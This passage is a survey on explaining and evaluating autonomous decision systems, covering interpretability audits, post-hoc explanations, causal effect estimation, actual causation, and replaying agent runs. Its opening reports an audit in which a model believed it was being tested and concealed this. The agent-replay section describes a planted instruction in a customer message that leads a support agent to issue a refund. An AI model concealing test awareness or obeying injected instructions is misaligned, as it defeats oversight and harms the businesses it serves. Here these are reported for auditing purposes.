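This training does not explicitly reward truthful descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on. They were useful in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, where they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. The researchers then corroborated these cases by other methods. Anthropic now uses such tools in monitoring its working systems. According to Lindsey, its interpretability team judged in December 2026 that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An accident investigator could reasonably use such a description to decide what to test next, but should not treat it as a finding.

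The same update announced that the team would put less emphasis on fully explaining how networks work and more on safety problems it could help with within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had described a similar change in December 2025. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. It reports that almost no neurons made sense in the last layer of an older image model, but 99% to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the architecture. If this holds for the models that banks and hospitals use, reading them directly will become easier. Someone who knew what each neuron responds to would still have to work out how thousands of them combined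 to refuse one applicant.

### The dispute over post-hoc explanation

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called on people to stop using post-hoc explanations of opaque models in high-stakes decisions and to use models they can understand directly instead. She argued that an explanation that matched the original model completely would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about some of the model's behaviour.

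Later critics added evidence and further objections. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) sets out many of these before answering them. One study found that explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. Another found that explanations offering no insight could inspire as much trust as real ones. Leonelli objects that someone who contests a decision by disputing a LIME explanation is arguing with an approximation that a separate program built, and the bank can concede the point without changing the refusal.

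Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that stand in for the whole model. A statement about a single decision can be much simpler than the model and still be exactly true. For example, a rerun can confirm that the application would have passed with repayments of €550. But people naturally draw conclusions about other cases from such a statement, and those conclusions may be wrong.

Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases, beyond what the recipient could tell from the decision alone. They prove that SHAP explanations are not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, and they obtain similar results for several other common methods. The two-feature example above suggests the reason, which is that too many different models fit the same numbers. Providing a finite number of additional explanations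 does not solve the problem.

The explanations become informative once the recipient knows that the model is simple enough, for instance that a decision tree is shallow or that small changes in the input cannot cause large jumps in the output. A lender could therefore make its explanations more useful by also documenting how stable its model is. The proof matters most to outsiders, such as a refused applicant who receives only the explanation, because the lender's engineers can run the model on as many other cases as they like.

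Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanation on practical grounds. Doctors often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, yet patients rely on those explanations. Explanations can also help users predict how a model will respond to different inputs. Their most concrete evidence is a 2024 study of radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with a saliency map, an overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the model, than with the opaque system alone. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

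That result concerns the radiologists' accuracy. A map that drew attention to a suspicious patch could help them even if it misrepresented what the network had used. Radiologists also benefit from being able to examine the patch themselves, whereas a borrower who is refused a loan has no equivalent image to check. Results elsewhere are mixed, and Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge studies in which explanations made people rely more uncritically on the machine or made the joint decisions worse.

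The comparison with doctors is partly fair, but institutions do not always accept explanations that people give after the event. American courts, for instance, distrust reasons that an agency supplies after making a decision. A hospital has good reason to use saliency maps if it has measured an improvement in its own staff's decisions when they use them. But if a patient later asks why the system missed a tumour, the hospital will need separate evidence that the map was faithful to how the system reached its result.

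Rudin's alternative works best on tabular data, when a short set of rules or a simple formula predicts well enough. Leonelli points out that a decision tree cannot replace a language model when the input is a doctor's letter. But designers can still limit what the model is allowed to decide.

### Deriving decisions in a form people can inspect

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that determines whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. A language model first translates the trial's criteria into logical conditions, such as "cancer is at stage IV". It then looks for each condition in the patient's record and marks the value as observed, filled in under a stated policy for missing data, or unresolved.

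A program called a solver then checks whether the logical and numerical conditions can all hold together. If they can, the patient is eligible. A second solver finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision. The paper calls these the pivotal conditions. Finally, a language model describes the result in ordinary prose for the clinician, including any assumptions about missing data.

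The paper compares VERDICT with systems in which a language model makes the decision itself. The researchers edited patients' records so that the reasons a system had given for rejecting them no longer applied, then ran the system again. The language-model systems reversed their decisions in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. In the rest, presumably either the system had relied on something it had not disclosed or the edit was faulty. A clinician judged about 80% of a sample of the edits valid, so faulty edits probably account for some of these cases.

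Language models also handled missing data inconsistently. Even when the researchers applied the policy to each condition for them, the models reached the required decision in only 71% to 81% of cases. VERDICT follows the policy every time, and changing the pivotal conditions always reverses its decision, because the solver derives its decision and the pivotal conditions from the same logic. This guarantee covers the translated version of the case, not the original documents.

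VERDICT's extra structure did not make it less accurate. On a standard measure that combines wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected patients, where 1 is perfect, VERDICT scored 0.900 on one benchmark with GPT-4.1, against 0.884 for the best competitor. On a second benchmark, with GPT-5-mini, it scored 0.828 against 0.776. A clinician who compared written rationales without knowing their source preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 cases against one competitor and 11 of 16 against another, with a few ties. These 32 comparisons by one clinician are limited evidence. The patient records were also synthetic.

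If the language model misses a fact in the record, the solver will derive the wrong decision without making a logical error. The researchers traced 59 disagreements between VERDICT and the second benchmark. Misreading the text caused 10 of them, and 31 came from handling missing information differently from the benchmark. Every condition links to its source text, so a reviewer has a fair chance of catching such errors and can then correct the value and run the solver again.

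*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a similar division for robots. A logical program makes the high-level decisions by choosing among plans that people wrote in advance, based on its goals and its current beliefs about the world. Machine learning handles only narrower tasks, such as recognising objects in camera images. All information passes through, or is copied to, the decision-making part of the system, where a component called the explainer stores it.

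In one example, a rover inspects drums in a nuclear waste store, and an operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of B. The explainer looks up the belief that triggered the change of plan and reports that the sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B. It could also display the camera image so that the operator can check whether the obstacle was real or a shadow.

An inspector can also ask about something the rover has not done, such as why it can't go to waypoint X. The explainer has the decision program test the instruction without moving the robot, and reports that X is closer to a drum than the rules allow. Engineers can use mathematical methods to check in advance that the program will never choose to break such a rule. Luckcuck and colleagues had not built the system, so nobody yet knows whether routing all the information through one place would slow a real robot down.

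Leonelli proposes having a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, make the decision. For a benefits claim, experts would specify how employment, income and residence affect eligibility, a language model would extract the values from the claimant's documents, and the network would calculate the result. A claimant could then dispute a particular link in the diagram. This too is only a design, and Leonelli considers translating documents into variables its least settled part.

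Designs like these suit decisions that people can express as rules or explicit probabilities, such as eligibility conditions and safe distances. They are less useful when the difficult part is recognition. A logical program can show that the rover turned because it detected an obstacle, but any explanation of why a neural network detected that obstacle will still be post-hoc.

### The model's output and its effects in the world

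All these kinds of explanation concern how a system arrived at its output. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, distinguishes questions about how a model turns inputs into outputs from questions about causes in the world the data describe. For example, "Why does the model favour male applicants?" is a question of the first kind, and "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question of the second.

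A faithful explanation can therefore show that a bank's model refused a small business a loan because its repayments were high, but not that the refusal made the business fail. The business might have closed anyway because its largest customer left.

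## Estimating what the system's decisions changed

A hospital or regulator reviewing an autonomous decision system usually wants to know whether the system's decisions improve outcomes across many cases. Finding out requires comparing what happened to the people affected with what would have happened under a stated alternative.

Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, start from two potential outcomes for each person: Y¹, the outcome with the action, and Y⁰, the outcome without it. The average causal effect is the difference between the averages of these outcomes over the same population:

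average causal effect = E[Y¹] − E[Y⁰]

Nobody can observe how the same person would fare both with and without the action. Analysts therefore have to estimate E[Y¹] from people who received the action and E[Y⁰] from people who did not. These estimates are biased if there is confounding, meaning that something affects both who receives the action and how they fare. A good decision system creates confounding by design, because it is meant to treat high-risk cases differently from low-risk ones.

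### A triage system that appears to harm patients

Suppose a hospital's triage system escalates some patients by sending an emergency team to examine them. Its designers made its decisions partly random so that they could evaluate it later. It escalates 80 of 100 severe patients and 20 of 100 mild ones. Of the 100 escalated patients, 25 deteriorate, compared with 18 of the 100 others, so escalation looks harmful.

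Comparing the overall deterioration rates of patients who were and weren't escalated is misleading because most of the escalated patients were severely ill to begin with. Within each severity group, escalated patients deteriorated less often. The rate for severe cases was 30% with escalation and 50% without it, and the rates for mild cases were 5% and 10%.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects the comparison. The analyst counts each patient 1/p times, where p is the probability that the system would take the action it took with that kind of patient. For example, the system escalated one in five mild patients, so each escalated mild patient counts as five.

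| Patients | Number | Deteriorated | Probability of the action taken | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted deteriorations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, escalated | 80 | 24 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 100 | 30 |
| Mild, escalated | 20 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Severe, not escalated | 20 | 10 | 0.2 | 5 | 100 | 50 |
| Mild, not escalated | 80 | 8 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 100 | 10 |

After weighting, 35 of 200 patients (17.5%) deteriorate with escalation and 60 of 200 (30%) deteriorate without it. Escalation therefore reduces deterioration by 12.5 percentage points. UC Davis' *IP Weighting and Marginal Structural Models* describes the weighted data as a pseudo-population, in which treatment no longer depends on the measured confounders. Here, both weighted groups are half severe and half mild.

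Large weights make the result sensitive to individual patients' outcomes. If one more of the 20 escalated mild patients had deteriorated, the estimate with escalation would have risen from 17.5% to 20%.

### Evaluating a policy before anyone uses it

A hospital can also use these records to estimate how a different policy would have performed, which is called off-policy evaluation. The weight becomes the probability of the action taken under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the new policy escalates every severe patient and no mild ones. Escalated severe patients and unescalated mild patients each get a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and everyone else gets zero. Those two groups had 24 and 8 deteriorations, so the estimate for the new policy is (24 + 8) × 1.25 = 40 deteriorations among 200 patients, compared with 43 under the existing policy, with the same number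 of escalations.

Escalating all 200 patients would apparently do even better, with 35 deteriorations. But that figure assumes the emergency team could see twice as many patients without taking longer to reach any of them. Hernán and Robins call it interference when one person's treatment affects another's outcome, and ordinary weighting does not account for it.

Weights become a bigger problem when the system makes a series of decisions about each patient. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), which evaluates treatment policies for intensive care, multiplies the ratios for all the decisions in a patient's stay. Suppose a stay involved ten actions, each of which doctors took half the time and the new policy would always have taken. That patient's weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a few such patients can determine the result.

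This weakness came up in an early dispute over learned treatment policies. The AI Clinician was a program that had learned to choose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. In 2018, researchers evaluated it using old intensive-care records and estimated that it would outperform doctors. Critics objected that the records left out some of what doctors had known, and that too few patients had received the treatments the program recommended. In 2025, the review *Beyond Prediction* found that studies still evaluated such policies in largely inconsistent ways.

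The direct method, an alternative to weighting, uses a statistical model to predict each patient's outcome under the new policy. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes this method as stable but sensitive to model errors, while weighting can be unbiased but extremely variable. Doubly robust estimation combines the two by starting with the model's predictions and using weighted records to correct their errors.

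Suppose the model predicts that 40% of severe patients would deteriorate if escalated, when the true rate is 30%, and correctly predicts 5% for mild patients. On its own, the model predicts 45 deteriorations if the hospital escalates all 200 patients. For the 80 severe patients whom the system did escalate, it predicts 32 deteriorations, but only 24 occurred. Multiplying that error of 8 by the weight of 1.25 gives 10, and 45 − 10 = 35, the correct number. If the model is right but the probabilities used for the weights are wrong, the model's errors average about zero and the correction changes little. The estimate can therefore be right when either the model or the probabilities are wrong, but not when both are.

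All three methods assume that the analyst knows about everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* therefore treats agreement between the methods as a useful check that does not test this assumption.

### What the record must preserve

For these calculations, a decision record needs the probability of the action, the information the system had at the time, and the later outcome. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that an evaluator needs to distinguish exactly those cases that would have different weights in the planned evaluation. Once the record gives such cases the same description, no amount of additional data can separate them.

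In the triage example, suppose the hospital keeps each patient's action and outcome but deletes their severity and the probability. If everyone who deteriorated was severe, escalation reduced the deterioration rate from 45% to about 16%. If as many of them as possible were mild, escalation raised it from about 11% to 53%. An analyst could not rule out either possibility from the remaining records, even knowing that the system escalated 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones.

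Keeping just the probability would be enough to recover the original figures of 17.5% and 30%. A hospital could therefore give an outside evaluator the probabilities, actions and outcomes without handing over medical histories. To evaluate a policy that uses age, the evaluator would also need patients' ages.

Analysts should adjust only for information from before the decision. Adjusting for something that escalation changed, such as oxygen levels after the team's visit, could hide part of the benefit.

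Missing outcomes can also bias an estimate, because people whose outcomes are missing may differ from the rest. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluated a health coach built on a language model, partly by users' satisfaction ratings. Users rated only some replies, and which ones they rated was partly predictable, so the researchers had to adjust for the missing ratings too. They also had to estimate the probabilities of the coach's actions from its logs, and they made no claim about the long-term value of a policy.

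### When the records are not enough

Many systems apply a fixed cut-off, so the probability of each action is always 0 or 1, and storing that probability does not help the analyst estimate what the decisions changed. If the triage system escalated every severe patient, there would be no unescalated severe patients to compare them with, and the weight for not escalating one would require dividing by zero. Every kind of patient must have some chance of each action, a condition called positivity. According to the University of Washington's *Modern Statistical Learning Methods for Observational Biomedical Data*, the average outcome that the analyst needs is undefined without positivity.

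Designers can solve this by randomizing some decisions where the right choice is uncertain. A bank could approve a small random share of applicants just below its cut-off, which would also show whether people it normally refuses would repay. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) reports that the probabilities a system assigns to its actions greatly affect the bias and variance of estimates from limited data. For example, an action that the system takes 1% of the time gets a weight of 100.

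Where randomising decisions is unacceptable, analysts can compare people just above and below the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied a Stanford hospital system that alerted staff when a patient's risk score reached 65 out of 100. Patients who peaked at 64 and 66 were probably much alike, but staff received an alert only for those at 66. The researchers analysed 963 patients within seven points of the cut-off and estimated that the alert, together with the staff meeting it triggered, reduced the risk of cardiac arrest, an emergency team call or transfer to intensive care by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

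That estimate applies to patients with scores near 65, and the effect could be quite different at 90. Gallo and colleagues found no clear effect on deaths. The hospital's database mixed real alerts with silent test alerts that never reached the care team, and the researchers could not reliably separate the two. They also could not tell which patients were receiving only comfort care when the system calculated their scores, although the hospital excluded such patients from the intervention.

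An unrecorded factor of this kind can bias any estimate from logs. If the triage system avoided escalating patients near the end of life and the hospital did not record which patients those were, the unescalated patients would be sicker than their recorded severity suggests. Escalation would then look more beneficial than it was.

Analysts can calculate how wrong the result could be. If they assume nothing about the outcomes they did not observe, escalation in the example could have done anything from reducing deterioration by 46.5 percentage points to increasing it by 53.5. Such a range always includes zero, so it is more useful to calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

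Of the 100 escalated patients, 25 deteriorated. If they had deteriorated at the same rates as unescalated patients of the same severity, 42 would have. If escalation had no average effect on these 100 patients, their risk without it must have been 25%, about 40% lower than their severity suggests. Doctors can judge whether leaving out end-of-life patients could plausibly explain a gap that large.

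Overrides cause a similar problem. If nurses cancel escalations for patients who look well, the patients the team examines will be sicker than those the system selected. Analysts can still estimate the effect of the system's orders by grouping patients by what it ordered. Estimating the effect of the examination itself is harder, because the nurses' reasons for cancelling are also related to the outcome, and nobody recorded the probability that they would cancel.

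A cut-off can still help estimate an intervention's effect when staff sometimes depart from it. *Can routine assessment of older people's mental health lead to improved outcomes* distinguishes a sharp design, in which the cut-off determines who is offered an intervention, from a fuzzy one, in which it only makes the offer more likely. Suppose crossing the cut-off makes an examination 60 percentage points more likely and deterioration 6 percentage points less likely. If the cut-off affects patients only through the examination, the examination reduces deterioration by 6 / 0.6 = 10 percentage points among patients who were examined only because they crossed the cut-off. This is another reason to record the order, any override and the final action separately.

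### Trials of systems in use

A randomised trial assigns the intervention by chance, so even unrecorded factors balance out on average. Such trials are still uncommon for many uses of AI. *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections*, a 2026 review, found ten eligible studies, only three of which tested a system in clinical practice.

Some of the best evidence comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, one or two radiologists read each mammogram in the AI group, depending on the software's risk score.

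The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result met the trial's criterion, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in the rate of false alarms. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of using one reader instead of two.

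*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a less favourable result from a trial in Kenya. The trial tested a tool that used the language model GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes and advise them during consultations. The clinicians made the final decisions, so the tool was decision support and not an autonomous system. The researchers randomised 103 clinicians at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

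Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, with a confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The direction of the difference probably changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it, while another contributed 24 without it and 329 with it. Neither comparison establishes a benefit. The researchers consider a large effect unlikely but cannot rule out a small one.

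*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study in the same network, found that clinicians with a nearly identical tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors over 39,849 visits. The later trial also found better diagnoses and treatment plans in clinicians' notes, but no clear reduction in treatment failures. A regulator that relied on error rates instead of patients' outcomes could therefore overestimate the benefit.

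Clinicians also often did not fully follow the tool's advice. Of 1,000 consultations with its most serious alerts, they followed the advice fully in 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Agweyu and colleagues analysed patients according to their clinician's assigned group, so the trial measured the effect of making the tool available.

Hospital warning systems have had mixed results. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to test an algorithm that analysed nurses' notes. The death rate was 0.55% in units with the algorithm and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

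Studies without randomisation can report equally impressive figures. RWJBarnabas Health, an American hospital group, introduced automatic alerts at 11 hospitals using the risk score that Gallo and colleagues had studied. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, in a study of 23,132 patients. But other changes over the same period could have contributed, and the researchers credit the whole programme, including staff training.

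Adding a comparison group can make an apparent improvement much less certain. The 2026 review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes an evaluation in which mortality appeared to fall after a system was introduced. When the researchers compared that change with the change in a control group, the estimate became imprecise and was compatible with no effect.

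Deployers that introduce a system site by site can get better evidence by randomizing the order of the sites. Each month, analysts compare sites that already have the system with sites still waiting for it, which separates the system's effect from general trends. Four South Korean hospitals followed such a schedule for a cardiac arrest warning system between April 2025 and March 2026, according to *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*. The researchers expect to submit the first results in 2027. RWJBarnabas piloted its alerts at one hospital before extending them to ten more, and randomizing the order of those ten would have made its results much more convincing.

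### Why an average cannot settle one person's case

Even a perfect trial does not show whether the system harmed a particular patient. Hernán and Robins imagine 20 people who might receive a heart transplant. Ten would die if all of them had the operation, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six people who would otherwise live and save six others.

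The triage figures are also consistent with different possibilities. Among 100 severe patients, 30 deteriorate if the system escalates all of them and 50 deteriorate if it escalates none. Both columns below fit those totals.

| Severe patients who would | If escalation harms nobody | If it harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorate either way | 30 | 0 |
| Deteriorate only without escalation | 20 | 50 |
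| Deteriorate only with escalation | 0 | 30 |
| Remain stable either way | 50 | 20 |

A severely ill patient who deteriorated after escalation might have deteriorated without it too, or might have stayed stable. A larger trial would measure the 30% and 50% more precisely, but it would not show which column is closer to the truth. To find out whether escalation caused the deterioration, an investigator needs evidence from the case itself, such as signs that the patient reacted to a drug the emergency team gave.

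## Finding which step caused a particular outcome

Philosophers call the cause of a particular event, such as one patient's deterioration or one applicant's rejection, its actual cause. Courts usually look for it with the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. For example, late braking caused a collision if the car would have stopped in time had it braked earlier. The test is less reliable when several checks in a system can each produce the same result, as in many autonomous systems.

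### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose a bank's software runs each loan application through a fraud filter and a credit model, and refuses any application that either one flags. If both flag the same application, the bank would still have refused it with only one of the flags, so according to the but-for test, neither flag caused the refusal.

Now suppose the filter runs first, and the software skips the credit model once the filter has blocked an application. The applicant's credit score is so low that the model would also have refused. The filter alone caused the refusal, but it fails the but-for test because the bank would have refused without it. Philosophers call this pre-emption. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the well-known example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have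 broken it a moment later.

The but-for test counts too many omissions as causes. If a warehouse robot runs into a worker and nobody presses the emergency stop, the supervisor's failure to press it passes the test, but so does the same failure by every other employee near a button and by a visitor walking past.

### Freezing what actually happened

Halpern's paper revises a definition that Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl first published in 2001. The analyst starts with a causal model M, which consists of variables and equations for how each depends on the others. The letter u stands for the background circumstances, and φ for the outcome. The symbol ⊨ means that a statement is true in the model, ¬φ means that the outcome does not occur, and [X ← x′] means that the analyst intervenes to set X to x′. X, which may be one variable or several, is an actual cause of φ by having the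 value x if three conditions hold:

1. (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The cause and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and a different value x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. The outcome disappears if the analyst changes X while freezing some other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

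In the pre-emption case, the credit model issued no refusal because it never ran. The analyst removes the filter's block, freezes the fact that the model issued no refusal, and finds that the application goes through, so the filter's block is a cause. The low credit score is not a cause, because raising it leaves the block in place whatever else the analyst freezes.

The frozen scenario is odd because a working credit model would have run and refused. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* discusses a version of the definition that excludes such unreasonable scenarios. Halpern justifies allowing them on the grounds that people explain events by what actually happened, and the model did not refuse anyone.

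When both checks ran and objected, removing one objection does not change the outcome, with or without freezing. The two objections together are a cause, and each is part of it. An applicant who clears up the fraud alert would still have to deal with the credit score. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this approach with the NESS test, a legal alternative that counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Each objection would count as a cause under that test.

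These conclusions depend on which variables the model includes. If the bank's record shows a fraud alert, a low score and a refusal, but not whether the credit model ran, nobody can tell pre-emption from two simultaneous grounds for refusal. Halpern also knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition of causation is right, and hopes only to show that this one is useful.

Any omission that passes the but-for test also meets the definition's conditions, so the definition does not reduce the number of omissions that count as causes. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, adds a theory of defaults, meaning assumptions about what normally happens. We would expect a supervisor paid to watch the robot, but not a visitor, to press the button. Someone has to decide what counts as normal, often by pointing to a duty, so an inquiry into an omission cannot entirely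 separate causation from breach.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern also treat causation as a matter of degree. An action's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action alone. An action that was not a cause gets 0.

If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each of the six majority voters could have reversed the result alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one voter's choice mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/(5+1), or 1/6. At 1,001–0, it would be 1/501. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) cites evidence that the measure reflects, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

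A component can work badly and still have a low degree of responsibility. If five fraud filters all block an honest applicant, each has a degree of 1/5, whereas a single filter that made the same mistake would have a degree of 1. A company could therefore lower every component's degree by adding redundant checks with the same flaw.

The degree of responsibility also doesn't account for what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern give the example of ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. The degree of blame is the degree of responsibility a person could expect to have given what they knew, so it is 1/10 for all ten. In a legal dispute, what someone should have known may matter more than what they knew. Neither measure accounts for intentions or the alternatives a person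 had, so neither is enough to determine moral responsibility.

### Replaying an agent with one step changed

All of this assumes the analyst can write down the equations. A bank can do so for two checks, but nobody can for an agent built on a language model, which draws each action at random from many possibilities. Researchers instead return to a step in the recorded run, change it, and let the agent continue.

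*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool for finding which of an agent's steps caused an outcome. The tool can sample an action again from the same model, force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the agent's history or switch to a different model. The agent then decides every later step again. Because the results vary, the tool repeats this many times and measures how the share of bad outcomes changes.

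In one example, a message to a customer-support agent contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call only carried out the decision the agent had made one step earlier, though someone reading the log might blame the call because it moved the money.

Two steps can also cause a failure together. In one of Shah's synthetic tests, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and judging by the reported figures, each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing one step while keeping the other's error cuts the chance of a bad outcome from 100% to 30%. Each step therefore seems to account for 70 percentage points, which adds up to 140, but redrawing both removes only 91. The Shapley value, which SHAP uses to divide a score among inputs, solves this by averaging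 each step's contribution over both orders of redrawing. A step contributes 70 points when redrawn first and 21 when redrawn second, for an average of 45.5. Shah's tool estimated 44 and 45 for the two steps.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests corrections to steps instead of resampling them. A language model proposes three small corrections to a step, and the step counts as causally responsible if at least one of them turns failure into success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). But the researchers re-executed the corrected runs on only one of their four benchmarks, a set of programming problems, where the method repaired 201 of 488 failures. On the other three, they relied on a prediction of whether the correction would have worked.

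If correcting a step makes a failed run succeed, that shows the change was enough to rescue the run, but the original error may be elsewhere, because a later step can sometimes make up for an earlier mistake. If the agent's later steps are random, a rerun can also succeed by chance, so the corrected step may be wrongly identified as the cause. For example, if each rerun has a 20% chance of succeeding regardless of the correction, at least one of three reruns will succeed 49% of the time.

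### Three ways to measure a step's effect

Anyone who replays a run has to decide what the later steps may do. Mahale examined the choices using a chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1:

- Step 0 is a coin toss that affects nothing.
- Step 1, a retrieval, produces 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- Step 2 is another coin toss that affects nothing.
- Step 3, a tool call, copies the retrieval's result with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise.

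The outcome Y is half the retrieval's result plus half the tool call's result. In the run under investigation, the four steps produced 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the actual outcome y was 1. Write aₖ for the action at step k and a′ₖ for a redrawn one. Mahale compares three effects, each averaged over the possible redraws:

- Marginal total effect: E[Y | do(aₖ := a′ₖ), later steps use new random draws] − y
- Total effect under the same randomness: E[Y | do(aₖ := a′ₖ), later steps reuse their original random draws] − y
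- Direct effect: E[Y | do(aₖ := a′ₖ), later steps keep their original actions] − y

| Step | Role | Marginal total effect | Total effect, same randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 | No influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The analyst first reruns the retrieval, which returns either 1 or 0. The tool call copies that value, and the outcome matches it. The average outcome is 0.5, compared with an actual outcome of 1, so the total effect is −0.5. To measure the direct effect, the analyst holds the tool call at 1, so the outcome is either 1 or 0.5. The average is then 0.75, giving a direct effect of −0.25. The other −0.25 of the total effect passed through the tool call.

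The direct effect relies on an unlikely sequence, because the tool call would produce 1 only one time in ten after a retrieval of 0. Mahale therefore recommends reporting the estimate together with how plausible the fixed steps are.

Step 0 has the same marginal effect as the retrieval, although it influences nothing. When the analyst redraws step 0 and lets everything after it vary, the retrieval varies too, and the average outcome falls to 0.5. Step 2 has the same marginal effect as the tool call for the same reason. Mahale proves that these matches occur on every run of the chain, so collecting more data would not distinguish the steps. Reusing the original random draws distinguishes them here, because later steps then change only if the redrawn step affects them.

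But a step can influence the outcome even when its total effect under the same randomness is zero. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval. A retrieval of 1 then leads to a tool call of 0, and vice versa, so the outcome is 0.5 either way. The retrieval's total effect is exactly zero because its two influences cancel out, though its direct effect still has a size of 0.25. They cancel exactly only because they have equal weight. Mahale found no exact zeros at the five other weightings tested.

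A zero effect can also mean that the step had no alternative. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, redrawing it would produce the same action every time, so all three of its effects would be zero and the analyst would learn nothing about its influence. Reports should therefore state how often redrawing a step changed its action.

The choice of effect also determines which step an investigator identifies as the cause. Shah's tool selects the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero. Shah calls this the point of commitment because redrawing any later step no longer prevents the failure. In Mahale's chain, the point of commitment is always the tool call, but the retrieval usually has the largest effect under the same randomness. The point of commitment helps decide where to put a last check before a harmful action. To find out why the agent was heading for that action,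 an investigator should look at the step with the largest effect under the same randomness.

### Asking a language model to read the log

Replay takes a lot of time and computing power, so many developers give the log to a language model and ask which step went wrong. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests this on 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Annotators had marked the decisive error in each run. In the original tests, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step where the error occurred was right only 14.2% of the time.

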